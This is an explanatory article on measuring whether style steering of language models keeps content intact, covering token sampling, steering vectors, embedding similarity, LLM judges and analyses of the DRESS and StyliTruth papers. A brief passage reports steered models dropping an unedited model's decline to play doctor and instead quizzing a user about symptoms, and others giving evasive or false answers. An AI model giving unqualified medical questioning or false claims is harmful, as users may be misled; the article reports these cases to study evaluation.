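# Measuring whether style steering of a language model preserves meaning

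## What style steering changes and what it should leave alone

Style steering means changing how a language model writes while keeping the content the same. A company may want its support chatbot to sound more polite, or a game studio may want a character that answers in Shakespearean English, but the information in the answers should not change. Diallo, Dworatzyk and colleagues (2026), in *The Effectiveness of Style Vectors for Steering Large Language Models*, define style as how something is said rather than what is said, and liken it to a filter over fixed content. Checking that the content stayed fixed requires comparing answers produced with and without steering. This comparison is difficult because a language model often gives different answers to the same question even without steering.

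### How a prompt becomes text

A language model works on tokens, which are words, pieces of words or punctuation marks from a fixed vocabulary. Hydari and Iqbal (2026), in *The Token Not Taken*, go through a single step of the computation. The model converts the text so far into a list of numbers for each position, and the list at the last position, the vector $h$, carries information from everything before it. Each token $i$ in the vocabulary has its own learned vector $w_i$ and a learned constant $b_i$. Its score as a candidate for the next token is

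$$z_i = w_i \cdot h + b_i$$

and the softmax function turns the scores into probabilities:

$$p_i = \frac{\exp(z_i/T)}{\sum_j \exp(z_j/T)}$$

Here $T$ is the temperature. A high temperature makes the probabilities more even, and a low one concentrates them on the top-scoring token. The software picks one token, appends it to the text and runs the computation again. *Large Language Models* (Baptista, Stuart and Tran, 2026) estimates that several paragraphs of English come to hundreds of tokens. An answer of that length therefore takes hundreds of picks, and each pick becomes part of the input for all the later ones.

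Suppose the prompt is "Why is the sea salty?" and only three tokens could start the answer:

| First token | Score | Probability at T = 1 | Probability at T = 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rivers | 2 | 0.665 | 1 |
| Rain | 1 | 0.245 | 0 |
| Salt | 0 | 0.090 | 0 |

At temperature 1, the software draws a pseudo-random number between 0 and 1. A number below 0.665 gives "Rivers", one between 0.665 and 0.910 gives "Rain", and anything higher gives "Salt". Setting $T = 0$ in the formula would mean dividing by zero, so software usually takes the top-scoring token every time instead. This is called temperature-zero or greedy decoding. It makes the choice repeatable, but Messing (2026) points out in *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* that it hides the model's uncertainty without removing it. In this example, a temperature-zero answer would not show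 that "Rain" had almost a one-in-four chance.

### Adding a style

The best-known form of steering acts on the hidden vectors inside the model. Diallo and colleagues ran about 54,000 Reddit comments with emotion labels through a model and averaged the hidden vectors for each emotion. To get a vector for joy, they took the average for joy and subtracted the mean of the averages for the other categories. The difference, $v$, is a direction in the model's internal space that separates joyful text from the rest. While the model generates an answer, the software adds a multiple of this direction:

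$$h' = h + \alpha v$$

Diallo and colleagues tried steering strengths $\alpha$ from 0 to 0.35, adding the matching vector at every layer. The steered model is the model with these vectors added, and the unedited model is the one without them.

If the steering vector $\alpha v$ were added at the last step, the score of token $i$ would change by exactly $\alpha\, w_i \cdot v$, where $w_i$ is the token's learned vector. The score would rise for every token whose vector points partly along $v$, whether that token is a harmless "doth" or a word that changes the claim. The formula doesn't distinguish style tokens from content tokens. In practice, the steering vector is usually added earlier, and later layers transform it in ways that are harder to predict.

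The simplest other way to change a model's style is to ask for the desired style in the prompt. Fine-tuning trains the model further on examples, which builds the style into its parameters. *Controlling Chat Style in Language Models via Single-Direction Editing* (Xu and Sheng, 2026) computes a style direction and writes it into the parameters with a single edit and no training. *Steering Language Models Before They Speak* (An, Park and colleagues, 2026) changes the model's token scores without changing its internals. The method measures how typical each token is of a target style, such as polite writing. At each step it takes the model's 100 highest-scoring candidates and adds a constant $\delta = 1.5$ to the scores of the half most typical of that style. At temperature 1, this multiplies the odds of a favoured token against an unfavoured one by $e^{1.5}$, or about 4.5.

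Stronger steering doesn't always produce more style. An and colleagues steered text towards a chosen reading level and had another language model classify the level. Its classifications were correct 65% of the time at $\delta = 1$ and 85% at $\delta = 1.5$, but accuracy fell at 2 and 2.5, which they attribute to a loss of fluency and coherence. Steering strength (the setting) therefore needs to be kept separate from style strength (how fully an output shows the target style).

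### Rewriting and open-ended answering

Much of the vocabulary for evaluating style comes from the older task of style transfer, which *From Theories on Styles to their Transfer in Text* (Troiano, Velutharambath and Klinger, 2022) defines as producing a new text from an input text and a desired stylistic attribute. The input fixes the content, so an evaluator can compare the output with it to find what is missing. Sometimes there is also a human-written version in the target style to compare with. *RT-SFT* (2026) uses four collections of this kind, one of them in Shakespearean English.

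A steered chatbot has no source text, so its answer to a question $q$ can only be compared with what the unedited model would have produced. *DRESSing Up LLM* (Ma, Xu and colleagues, 2025) writes the unedited model's answer as $M(q)$ and the steered model's as $M'(q)$. At any temperature above zero, $M(q)$ is one sample from many possible answers, although the notation makes it look fixed.

How closely a steered answer should match an unedited one depends on the prompt. *The Curious Case of Neural Text Degeneration* (Holtzman, Buys and colleagues, 2019) distinguishes directed generation, where the input tightly constrains the output, as in translation, from open-ended generation, where many continuations are plausible. It places some kinds of dialogue in between, and question answering probably belongs there too. *Generation Space Size* (2025) draws a similar line between factual questions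 and requests such as a unicorn poem. Two unedited answers about sea salt will probably overlap a lot, but two unedited unicorn poems may share little beyond their subject, so it would be odd to fault a steered poem for failing to match one of them.

### The three usual measures

Evaluators usually score style strength, content preservation and fluency. Content preservation is how much of the meaning of the comparison text an output keeps, apart from the requested style. Fluency is how natural and grammatical the output is. None of these scores is enough alone. *Evaluating Style-Personalized Text Generation* (2025) describes a known way to cheat on style scores by returning random sentences written in the target style. For example, a line copied from *Hamlet* would score very well on Shakespearean style even if the task was to explain something about the sea.

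Researchers usually measure style strength with a classifier, a program trained to recognise the target style. They often measure fluency with perplexity, which is higher when a language model predicts the text less well. Older work on content preservation mostly counted words shared with a reference. A common alternative is embedding similarity. A neural network called an encoder assigns each text a vector, and the similarity of two texts is the cosine of the angle between their vectors, which is 1 when the vectors point the same way. The encoder may respond to tone and wording as well as meaning, so a low score doesn't by itself show that content was lost.

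The other common tool is the LLM judge, a language model prompted to score or compare outputs. The prompt specifies what the judge should assess. *Measuring, Localizing, and Reducing the AI-Like Writing Style of Post-Trained LLMs* (2026) includes a fluency prompt with a five-point scale and an instruction to disregard content, accuracy and relevance.

A general quality score is a poor substitute for a measure of content preservation. Xu and Sheng had GPT-4 rate answers against a reference answer that GPT-4 had also written and that counted as a 10. Averaged over eight styles, the unedited model scored 7.89, the same model with a style prompt 7.62, and the steered model 7.13. (The prompt also produced the requested style slightly more often than steering did, 0.99 against 0.95, although the paper's text claims the reverse. The steered model did do better on blends of two styles.) These scores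 can't show whether steering removed content, because a steered answer could make entirely different points from the unedited one and still score 7, and an answer that made all the same points could lose marks for clumsy verse.

### Where a difference can come from

Here are three invented answers to the question about the sea. The first two come from the unedited model at temperature 1, and the third from the steered model.

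- Plain answer: "Rivers dissolve salt from rocks and carry it to the sea. The water evaporates and the salt stays behind."
- Second plain answer: "Rain and rivers wear salt out of rocks and wash it into the sea. Vents on the sea floor add more."
- Shakespearean answer: "Good sir, the rivers rob the rocks of salt and bear it to the deep, where it doth bide for ever."

The first and third answers differ in both style and content. "Good sir" and "doth" are differences of style, which the user asked for. In content, the Shakespearean answer omits evaporation and adds the claim that the salt stays for ever, which is false if taken literally, since some of it ends up in rock again.

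Like the steered answer, the second plain answer doesn't mention evaporation. It also mentions vents on the sea floor, which neither of the other answers does. These differences between the plain answers are sampling noise, meaning differences between outputs that come only from the random choice of tokens. The missing evaporation in the steered answer could be sampling noise too, and so could "for ever", which might appear if we sampled more plain answers. We can't tell whether steering caused either difference by comparing one answer of each kind.

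The measuring tool can also introduce error. A word-overlap score counts "carry" and "bear" as a mismatch, and "the sea" and "the deep" as only half the same, though each pair means the same thing here. Human raters are prone to measurement error too. In *AuthorMix* (2026), a study of rewriting in the style of particular authors, people rated 250 outputs. Their agreement, measured by Krippendorff's alpha (1 is perfect, 0 is chance), was 0.32 for meaning, 0.19 for fluency and 0.11 for style. LLM judges also differ from one another. When Messing broke down the uncertainty in the average score on a safety benchmark, differences among three judge models accounted for 43.8% of the variance, and the wording of the prompt on its own for less than 0.5%. The shares may differ for judgements of meaning, but they are a reason to try more than one judge.

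The choice of questions also matters. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Wang, 2025) distinguishes two sources of noise: differences among the answers generated for the same question, and the choice of which questions to test. Generating more answers to a question about sea salt reduces only the noise from the first source.

### Who decides what counts as style

All of this assumes that an evaluator can tell a change of style from a change of content. That is easy for "doth" but harder for politeness. Troiano and colleagues give the example of turning "You are wrong" into "I think you might be mistaken", which is more polite but also less certain. In small talk nobody would mind. But if a chatbot's warning that two medicines are dangerous together became a suggestion that they might not be ideal together, most people would say that the content had changed.

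Separating style from meaning is even harder with sentiment. Many style-transfer systems treat positive and negative sentiment as two styles, so they turn a review praising a restaurant's "awesome pizza" into one about its "awful pizza". Troiano and colleagues doubt that this is a change of style, since the new sentence makes the opposite claim about the pizza. They keep sentiment in their survey mainly because so much research uses it. One response in the research they review is to preserve only a text's purpose, such as making a criticism, rather than its full meaning.

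Emotion, which Diallo and colleagues steer as a style, has the same doubtful status in the survey. In one of the survey's examples, a frightened driver was about to knock down a pedestrian, but in the joyful version the driver "wanted to" do it. Xu and Sheng's list of styles raises a different difficulty because it includes concise and verbose. A concise answer leaves things out by design, so an evaluator who counts every omission as lost content will mark down outputs that did what the user asked.

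Researchers still disagree about whether style and content separate cleanly. *Same Origin, Different Verdicts* (2026), a study of machine-text detection in Russian, cites work that found no clean separation inside one family of neural networks, but also applied studies that still measure style as a separate quantity and get usable numbers. An evaluator doesn't have to resolve this dispute, but does have to decide, preferably before scoring anything, which changes the requested style permits. For example, an evaluator who reads "for ever" in the Shakespearean answer as a flourish would not lower the steered model's score for content preservation, but one who reads it as a claim about geology would, because that claim is an error that the plain answers don't contain.

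## How two published steering studies measured preservation

Ma and colleagues designed DRESS, a steering method, to change a chatbot's style without changing its content. They presented it in 2025 at ICLR, a machine-learning conference, and scored content preservation separately. In *StyliTruth* (2026), Shen, Sun and colleagues compared DRESS with their own method and also tested whether the answers were true.

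### How DRESS edits the model

DRESS adds steering vectors to the outputs of some of a language model's attention heads, the units in each layer that collect information from earlier tokens and output a vector. To find the steering vectors, Ma and colleagues needed pairs of answers with the same meaning in different styles. They had GPT-4 put lines from Shakespeare's plays into modern English and rewrite ordinary chatbot answers to general questions in Shakespearean style. For a second style, in Chinese, they did the same with dialogue from the eighteenth-century novel *Dream of the Red Chamber*.

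The pairs don't always match exactly. In one printed example, a travel budget of $2000 became "two thousand crowns", so the two answers differ in currency as well as style.

Next they trained a simple classifier on each head's output to tell styled answers from ordinary ones, and kept the 64 heads where it was most accurate. In each of these heads they subtracted the ordinary answer's vector from the styled answer's vector for every pair, and found the 16 directions $v_1, \dots, v_{16}$ that accounted for most of the differences. While the steered model writes, the output $u$ of each chosen head becomes

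$$u' = u + \sum_{i=1}^{16} \lambda\,(1+\gamma_i)\,\beta_i\, v_i$$

Here $\beta_i$ is how far, on average, styled answers lie from ordinary ones along $v_i$, and $\lambda$ is the steering strength, set to 3. The software recomputes $\gamma_i$, which lies between −1 and 1, at every token. $\gamma_i$ is high when moving along $v_i$ would bring the current output closer to the average styled one. Steering along $v_i$ therefore weakens where the text already has that part of the style.

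### The test and its results

Ma and colleagues tested DRESS on Qwen-1.5-14B-Chat, an open-weight chatbot from Alibaba, with 400 questions per style. Half were lines of dialogue from the plays or the novel, and half were general requests, such as help with choosing a laptop. They measured style strength as the share of steered answers that a trained classifier assigned to the target style. For content preservation, they used the average embedding similarity between the unedited answer $M(q)$ and the steered answer $M'(q)$:

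$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{q} \cos\big(e(M(q)),\, e(M'(q))\big)$$

where $e$ is an encoder called BGE. Their fluency score was $1/(1+\log \text{PPL})$, where PPL is the perplexity of the steered answer under the unedited model. A perplexity of 4.6, for example, gives a fluency score of about 0.40. They multiplied the three scores to get an overall score.

The DRESS paper compares its method with a style prompt containing three examples, fine-tuning, and four older steering methods. Mean-Centring adds the average difference between styled and ordinary text, and RepE adds the main direction of those differences. ITI steers along one direction in selected attention heads, and TrFr combines several directions. The table gives the results as percentages.

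| Method | Shakespeare: style | Similarity | Overall | *Dream*: style | Similarity | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt | 98.0 | 69.9 | 25.9 | 93.0 | 66.2 | 22.7 |
| Fine-tuning | 95.5 | 69.8 | 24.5 | 85.3 | 69.0 | 23.5 |
| Mean-Centring | 94.5 | 71.5 | 23.9 | 77.5 | 63.6 | 15.5 |
| RepE | 94.5 | 65.2 | 21.1 | 58.5 | 67.7 | 16.7 |
| TrFr | 99.3 | 70.8 | 26.8 | 99.0 | 69.7 | 23.4 |
| ITI | 99.5 | 70.5 | 25.5 | 84.7 | 70.3 | 21.8 |
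| DRESS, fixed strength | 99.0 | 71.2 | 26.9 | 89.0 | 70.9 | 23.8 |
| DRESS | 99.5 | 73.3 | 28.9 | 97.0 | 70.8 | 29.1 |

On Shakespeare, DRESS had the highest similarity, 73.3 against 71.5 for Mean-Centring and 70.5 for ITI. DRESS and ITI had the same style score, so weaker styling probably doesn't explain the gap between them. On *Dream of the Red Chamber*, the better methods had nearly the same similarity, with DRESS at 70.8, ITI at 70.3 and TrFr at 69.7, though DRESS had a higher style score than ITI.

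The overall score overstates DRESS's gain in preservation on the *Dream* style. DRESS scored 24% higher overall than fine-tuning, the next-best approach, but its similarity was less than 3% higher. Its style score was 14% higher and its fluency 6% higher. Shen and colleagues later used the same formula and reported a more extreme case, in which two methods had nearly equal overall scores on *Dream*, 0.153 and 0.155, although one had a similarity of 0.46 and the other 0.66. For content preservation, the similarity score alone is a better measure than the product.

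### What a similarity of 73.3 means

It is hard to say whether 73.3 is good, because the encoder responds to wording as well as meaning. A perfect Shakespearean rewrite of the unedited model's answers would probably score below 100 even if it kept all the content. If such rewrites scored 75, DRESS would have lost almost nothing, but if they scored 95, it would have lost a lot. Ma and colleagues didn't report this score, though they already had a GPT-4 prompt for making the rewrites, which they used to produce half of their training pairs.

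Their other results suggest that style accounts for only part of the gap between the similarity scores and 100. When they repeated the test on LLaMA-3-8B, a smaller model from Meta, the classifier found the target *Dream of the Red Chamber* style in only 38.8% of the answers produced with the style prompt. The prompted answers had an average similarity of 71.4. DRESS put 85.3% of its answers into the style and scored 71.1. If style were the main thing lowering the score, the prompted answers should have scored much higher than those from DRESS, since most of them weren't in the style. They may have lost points for differences in content, or only in wording.

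The main table has no confidence intervals or other measure of uncertainty. A separate experiment, in which Ma and colleagues gave DRESS less training data, gives some indication of how much the scores vary. On *Dream of the Red Chamber*, its similarity was 70.8 with all the data, 71.1 with half and 70.0 with a tenth. A half-point gap between DRESS and ITI is therefore within this variation. The Shakespeare gap of 2.8 points looks more reliable, and DRESS also scored higher than ITI on LLaMA-3-8B, by 75.0 to 73.2.

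DRESS did not keep that lead in every test. Shen and colleagues compared it with ITI on four models in Shakespearean style. DRESS had the higher similarity on two of them, including Qwen-1.5-14B-Chat. On Qwen2-7B it scored 0.55 against ITI's 0.73, and on Llama-3-8B it scored 0.66 against 0.68, the reverse of the order that Ma and colleagues found. The test questions were different, so this isn't strictly a failed replication, but it makes claims of a general advantage for DRESS hard to support.

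Another possible problem is that Ma and colleagues tuned the methods on the test questions. They searched for the best settings of every method but describe only a training set and a test set. The guide to their code, *DRESS LLM* (Ma, Xu and colleagues, 2025), lists test files whose names begin with "Valid", the usual abbreviation for data used in tuning. If they did tune on the test questions, the published scores would be somewhat too high, possibly by different amounts for different methods.

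In an appendix, they say they set the temperature to 0 to remove "the instability in metric computation caused by random sampling". The code guide lists 64 heads and a strength of 3, but no decoding setting. At temperature 0, random sampling can't explain why a steered answer about the sea leaves out evaporation. However, a tiny change from steering can still flip a close choice between two tokens and so change the rest of the answer.

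### The GPT-4 rating and the tourist question

Ma and colleagues also used GPT-4 as a judge. They gave it the question and the steered answer, and it returned a whole-number score from 0 to 10. Their prompt said that the answer should sound like a character in Shakespeare and that its meaning should fit the question. On Shakespeare, DRESS averaged 8.85 and ITI averaged 8.60.

GPT-4 did not receive the unedited answer, so it could not judge whether the steered answer preserved its meaning. It also gave a single score for style and fit to the question, so a middling score could reflect weakness in either.

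One printed example is a good test of the rating. A user asks, "Which of these tourist attractions is the most visited?", but gives no list. The unedited model asks for the list. The DRESS model also replies that the question is incomplete, but asks for "a land or region" instead. The ITI model lists the Great Wall of China, the Colosseum and a royal park in London.

Ma and colleagues count this case in favour of DRESS, and I expect most evaluators of preservation would agree, since only the DRESS model kept the request for more information. But a user would answer the unedited model with a list of attractions and the DRESS model with the name of a country. A judge who sees only the question might reasonably prefer ITI's reply, which at least names some attractions. Embedding similarity might not separate the two steered replies by much, because both are about which tourist attraction people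 visit most. The paper gives no scores for individual answers, so there is no way to check.

One example in the appendix reflects less well on DRESS. A 35-year-old called John asks what medical questions the chatbot would like to ask him. The unedited model replies that it has no authority to ask any and suggests seeing a professional. The DRESS model asks John whether his blood is hot or cold and whether phlegm is blocking his lungs. The ITI model also asks about his ailments. Both steered models drop the refusal, which would be hard to call a change of style.

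In a contrasting case, a user asks for a meeting with the boss next Monday at 2PM. The unedited model only agrees to help, while the DRESS model repeats the day and the hour. The steered answer is more useful, but it would score lower on a strict measure of preservation because it adds details.

### Preserving an answer and getting it right

Sometimes the unedited answer is wrong. In one test line, from *The Merchant of Venice*, a waiting-woman asks her lady whether she remembers a Venetian, "a Scholler and a Souldior". The unedited model misread "Lady" as the Venetian's name and replied that she was a scholar and soldier. The DRESS model preserved this mistake and wrote fondly of a scholarly "Dame of Venesia".

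Embedding similarity compares the steered answer with the unedited answer, whereas correctness compares it with the facts. If the unedited answer is right, a steered answer that preserves its meaning will usually do well on both measures. If the unedited answer is wrong, a steered model that corrects the error has not preserved the content. Someone studying how a style edit changes a model will want to measure both, but a company choosing a chatbot may care only whether the final answer is true.

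Shen and colleagues set out to keep answers true while changing their style. Their method, StyliTruth, builds on DRESS and adds a second set of directions, which they found by comparing truthful with untruthful answers. Some heads respond to both style and truth, so a push towards Shakespeare in those heads could also push towards falsehood. In such a head, let the rows of $\Delta_t$ be the differences between truthful and untruthful answers, and let the columns of $V_s$ be the style directions. StyliTruth removes the part of the truth differences that lies along the style directions:

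$$\tilde{\Delta}_t = \Delta_t\,(I - V_s V_s^\top)$$

The remaining truth directions are at right angles to the style directions, and StyliTruth steers along both sets at once. It therefore does more than edit style, because the truth steering is supposed to change the content when the unedited model gets a question wrong.

### What StyliTruth found

Shen and colleagues took their questions from TruthfulQA, a benchmark of 817 questions that people often get wrong because of common misconceptions, and from a Chinese translation of it. They measured style and similarity much as Ma and colleagues had. To measure truthfulness, they had GPT-4o judge separately whether each answer was correct and whether it was helpful, then reported the share that passed both checks. An answer like "I don't know" might pass the first check but fail the second.

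The table compares StyliTruth with five other steering methods on Qwen-1.5-14B-Chat. CAA is similar to Mean-Centring, LM Steer transforms the model's output embeddings, and the prompt vector is a steering vector made from a style prompt.

| Method | Shakespeare: style | Similarity | True and informative | *Dream*: style | Similarity | True and informative |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LM Steer | 0.39 | 0.65 | 24% | 0.08 | 0.65 | 60% |
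| Prompt vector | 0.99 | 0.74 | 8% | 0.99 | 0.46 | 22% |
| CAA | 0.81 | 0.62 | 14% | 0.96 | 0.49 | 29% |
| ITI | 0.99 | 0.76 | 19% | 0.98 | 0.35 | 10% |
| DRESS | 0.98 | 0.82 | 33% | 0.99 | 0.49 | 31% |
| StyliTruth | 0.98 | 0.84 | 39% | 0.91 | 0.66 | 50% |

In Shakespearean style, ITI, DRESS and StyliTruth rank in the same order on similarity and on truth. But the prompt vector had a higher similarity than LM Steer (0.74 against 0.65) and a lower share of answers that were both true and informative (8% against 24%). An evaluator who used similarity as a proxy for truth would have ranked those two methods in the wrong order.

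The similarity and truth columns may be based on different sets of answers. Every truth score in this comparison is a multiple of 1/72 and every style score is a multiple of 1/80, so Shen and colleagues probably scored truth on 72 answers and style on 80. If so, the difference between StyliTruth's truth score in Shakespearean style (39%) and DRESS's (33%) is four answers, which is small for a test of that size.

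Similarity scores also aren't comparable between the two papers. DRESS scored 70.8 on *Dream of the Red Chamber* in its own paper and the equivalent of 48.8 in Shen and colleagues' paper, with the same base model. The two papers used different questions and may have used different encoders. Shen and colleagues don't explain the drop.

StyliTruth had an advantage over the other methods because its truth directions also came from TruthfulQA, but this doesn't seem to account for its lead on the Chinese questions. When Shen and colleagues steered towards style and truth together but left out the step that separates them, only 32% of the answers were true and informative, about the same as for DRESS. The full method reached 50%.

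In the same comparison on three other models, StyliTruth had the best Shakespearean truth score on all of them. These extra results appear to contain at least one error, because all eight CAA scores for Qwen2-7B in the *Dream* style match those for Qwen-1.5-14B-Chat to four decimals.

### Which answers counted as true

GPT-4o received the question and the answer, with an instruction to ignore style. It did not receive TruthfulQA's reference answers, so it had to rely on what it had learned in training. The examples that Shen and colleagues print show that this kind of judgement isn't simple.

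The paper's main illustration of a loss of truth is the DRESS model's answer when asked which birds can add up numbers as well as humans. The answer begins "N neth erst been documented", apparently a garbled attempt at "it has never been documented". The excerpt at the front of the paper stops after a remark that parrots, magpies and canaries have some ability with numbers. The full answer, in the appendix, adds that they cannot match human precision. It has serious fluency problems, but its content is roughly right.

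Shen and colleagues include a false answer among their examples of StyliTruth combining style with factual accuracy. Asked what scholars in the Middle Ages thought about the shape of the Earth, the steered model answered that they generally believed it was flat, a misconception that TruthfulQA is meant to catch.

Some of the other failures were evasions. Asked whether Apple computers can get viruses, the ITI model replied in the style of *Dream of the Red Chamber* with, roughly, "Who cares!" In the same style, the DRESS model advised getting online first and worrying about it if something went wrong. Neither reply makes a false claim about computers, so an evaluator looking for errors would want to count them separately from false claims such as Sweden having the most Nobel laureates, which both models said in Shakespearean style.

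### The missing score for the unedited model

Shen and colleagues call the loss of truth under style steering a "collapse", but the comparison above leaves out the unedited model, and they don't report its score on the English questions anywhere. Without that score, readers can't tell whether DRESS's 33% is a collapse from, say, 70% or a slight drop from 35%.

For the Chinese questions, the unedited model's score is probably in another table, which gives results for different numbers of directions in each head. The row with zero directions should be the unedited model, since nothing is added to the model's vectors, and its near-zero overall style score fits. In that row, 68% of the answers were true and informative, compared with 50% for StyliTruth and 31% for DRESS. On this evidence, DRESS did reduce the share of true and informative answers, and StyliTruth prevented about half of that loss.

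The 68% may not hold for English, because the Chinese prompt was more lenient. With the English prompt, GPT-4o decided whether an answer was correct, but with the Chinese one it decided only whether the answer was correct "to some extent". The Chinese wording for helpfulness was also more lenient.

Even the Chinese figures don't show how many answers changed. If there were 72 questions, the unedited model got 49 right and StyliTruth got 36, a net loss of 13. If StyliTruth corrected $c$ of the unedited model's 23 wrong answers, it must have turned $13 + c$ right answers into wrong ones, which could be anywhere from 13 to 36. Shen and colleagues would need to publish results for each question to settle this.

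The conference paper and the earlier preprint, *StyliTruth* (Shen, Sun and colleagues, 2025), also omit the decoding temperature. The conference paper mentions only fixed random seeds. Fixed seeds let other researchers reproduce the answers, but if the temperature was above zero, the comparison still includes sampling noise.

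## How sampling noise enters a similarity score

Drawing many answers from each model is one way to separate sampling noise from the effect of an edit. In *Statistical Hypothesis Testing for Auditing Robustness in Language Models*, Rauba, Wei and van der Schaar (2025) propose this for any change to a model or its prompt. They compare how similar the original answers are to those produced after the change with how similar the original answers are to each other. They build a permutation test on this comparison, but simple averages are enough to show how a raw similarity score can mislead.

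### Three similarities for one prompt

Suppose that both models answer the question about the sea many times, and that we scale the encoder's vector for each answer to length 1, so that the cosine of two vectors equals their dot product. Three averages describe the answers:

- $a$ is the expected similarity of two independent answers from the unedited model.
- $b$ is the expected similarity of two independent answers from the steered model.
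- $c$ is the expected similarity of one answer from each.

A raw similarity score estimates $c$. The self-similarity baseline is $a$, averaged over the prompts in the test.

Let $\mu_0$ be the average vector of all the answers that the unedited model could give, weighted by their probabilities, and let $\mu_1$ be the same average for the steered model. If $X$ and $X'$ are the vectors of two independent unedited answers, then

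$$a = E[X \cdot X'] = E[X] \cdot E[X'] = |\mu_0|^2$$

The middle step relies on independence: in each coordinate, the expected product of two independent numbers is the product of their expected values. The same reasoning gives $b = |\mu_1|^2$ and $c = \mu_0 \cdot \mu_1$. The squared distance between the two average vectors is therefore

$$|\mu_0 - \mu_1|^2 = |\mu_0|^2 + |\mu_1|^2 - 2\,\mu_0 \cdot \mu_1 = a + b - 2c$$

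Each answer's vector has length 1, but their average is shorter unless all the vectors are the same, because vectors pointing in different directions partly cancel. A high $a$ means the unedited model's answers are consistent, and $1 - a$ is their variance around the average. *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* (Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues, 2026) uses this identity to measure how diverse a model's answers are.

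### One raw score, several meanings

The distance can be very different for the same raw score, as these invented cases show:

| Case | $a$ | $b$ | Raw score $c$ | Squared distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The edit does nothing | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0 |
| The average answer moves | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.68 | 0.24 |
| The steered answers are more varied | 0.80 | 0.60 | 0.68 | 0.04 |
| The steered answers are less varied | 0.80 | 0.95 | 0.80 | 0.15 |

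When the edit does nothing, both models have the same distribution of answers, so all three similarities are 0.80. A reader who expects perfect preservation to score 1 would mistake the 0.20 gap for a loss of meaning.

A raw score of 0.68 looks worse, and it does reflect a large move if $a$ and $b$ are both 0.80. If $b$ is 0.60, however, 0.68 is close to the highest possible score, because a dot product can't exceed the product of the two vectors' lengths, which here is $\sqrt{0.80 \times 0.60}$, or about 0.69. The two average vectors point almost the same way in this case, with a cosine of 0.98 rather than the 0.85 they have when $b$ is 0.80. The steered model gives much the same answer on average, but its individual answers vary more around that average. This may still be a problem, since a support chatbot with erratic answers about refunds would annoy customers. But it would need a different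 fix from a chatbot that always left out the same condition.

In the last case, comparing the raw score only with $a$ would miss the change, because both are 0.80 even though the distance is 0.15. This could happen if a style edit made the model more repetitive, for example by starting every answer with "Good sir". An evaluator therefore needs several answers from the steered model as well as from the unedited one.

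The distance still mixes style with content. If an edit moves the average vector by $s$ through style and by $t$ through content, then

$$|\mu_0 - \mu_1|^2 = |s|^2 + |t|^2 + 2\,s \cdot t$$

More sampling gives a better estimate of the total but doesn't separate $s$ from $t$. Because encoders respond to style, a distance of 0.24 could come entirely from words like "doth".

A distance of zero doesn't guarantee that the content is the same either. Suppose half of the unedited answers mention evaporation and the other half mention vents on the sea floor, while half of the steered answers mention both and the other half mention neither. The two average vectors could be nearly equal, although a user of the steered model would get neither fact half the time.

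### Estimating the distance from a few answers

With $k$ answers from a model, the natural estimate of its self-similarity $a$ is the average similarity over all $k(k-1)/2$ pairs of different answers. Averaging the $k$ vectors and squaring the length of the result overestimates $a$ by $(1-a)/k$ on average, because this also compares each answer with itself, at a similarity of 1.

The error can be as large as a real effect. If two identical models have a self-similarity of 0.80 and each answers a prompt ten times, the shortcut gives an average squared distance of 0.04, although the true distance is zero. Adding prompts doesn't reduce this bias, because it is the same on each one. Schaeffer and colleagues correct for it by leaving out comparisons of an answer with itself.

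After the correction, the estimated distance for some prompts will be negative. An evaluator should keep these values when averaging, since replacing them with zero would bring back an upward bias. Estimating $a$ or $b$ takes a pair of answers from the same model, so the evaluator needs at least two answers from each model per prompt.

### How alike repeated answers are

The value of 0.80 in these examples is realistic for at least one encoder. In *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) put 100 open-ended queries from real chatbot users to more than 70 language models and reported 25 of the models in detail. They drew 50 answers per query at temperature 1 and measured the similarity between answers with an OpenAI encoder. The average similarity exceeded 0.8 for 79% of model-query pairs and fell below 0.6 for about 3%.

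Jiang and colleagues also compared answers from different models, and the average similarity for each pair of models ranged from 0.71 to 0.82. A steered model that scored 0.75 against its unedited version on this scale would therefore be about as similar to it as another company's model might be. This comparison doesn't apply to DRESS's score of 73.3, because Ma and colleagues used a different encoder and different questions.

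Schaeffer and colleagues repeated the measurement with 15 models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, asking for metaphors about 12 topics. The average similarity within a model was 0.805, close to the earlier result, but it varied by topic, averaging 0.854 for metaphors about time and 0.741 for metaphors about food. A raw score of 0.80 would be below the baseline for time and above the one for food, so an evaluator who wants to know which answers changed needs a separate baseline for each prompt.

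Their results also show how large the invented distance of 0.24 is. Their diversity figures imply an average similarity of about 0.65 between metaphors from two different models. With a self-similarity of 0.805 for each model, the squared distance between them is about 0.31. An edit that moved a model by 0.24 on these prompts would have covered about three-quarters of the squared distance to a typical other model.

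The two research groups disagree about what a similarity of 0.8 means. Jiang and colleagues treat it as a sign that models keep repeating the same ideas. Schaeffer and colleagues object that answers to the same prompt share a topic, a language and a register, which raises their similarity even when their ideas differ. They tested this on answers that Jiang and colleagues had collected from 43 models, using a language model to label each answer's main idea. Pairs with different main ideas, such as one answer comparing time to a river and another comparing it to a thief, still had a median similarity of 0.70. Grouping the answers by their vectors instead gave a median of 0.72.

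I think this objection is right about measuring preservation. A baseline of 0.80 doesn't mean that the unedited model keeps making the same points. Different ideas typically score only about 0.1 lower, which also leaves little room on the scale. When Schaeffer and colleagues used cosine similarity to tell pairs with a shared idea from pairs without one, the pair with the shared idea scored higher about 73% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

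Average similarity can be higher even when fewer answers share an idea. Across the metaphors from all 15 models, the most common idea appeared in 24% of the labelled answers about hope and 42% of those about travel. Yet the answers about hope had a slightly higher average similarity, about 0.68 compared with 0.65 for travel.

### Sampling changes style too

Repeated answers also differ in style. In *Sampling Reveals Style*, Mallavarapu and Gu (2026) tested this with 20 prompts, such as one asking for a message to congratulate a team on a project launch. For each prompt they drew 30 answers at temperature 0.9, with no instruction about style. They averaged the model's hidden vectors over each answer and found the two directions along which the 30 averages varied most. Then they steered the model both ways along each direction and had another language model name the main difference in style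 between the results.

For the congratulations message, one of these directions was formality. Steering one way gave "Hey Team! Mission accomplished", and the other way gave "Greetings esteemed colleagues". These outputs exaggerate the variation in the samples because Mallavarapu and Gu pushed the model towards the extremes.

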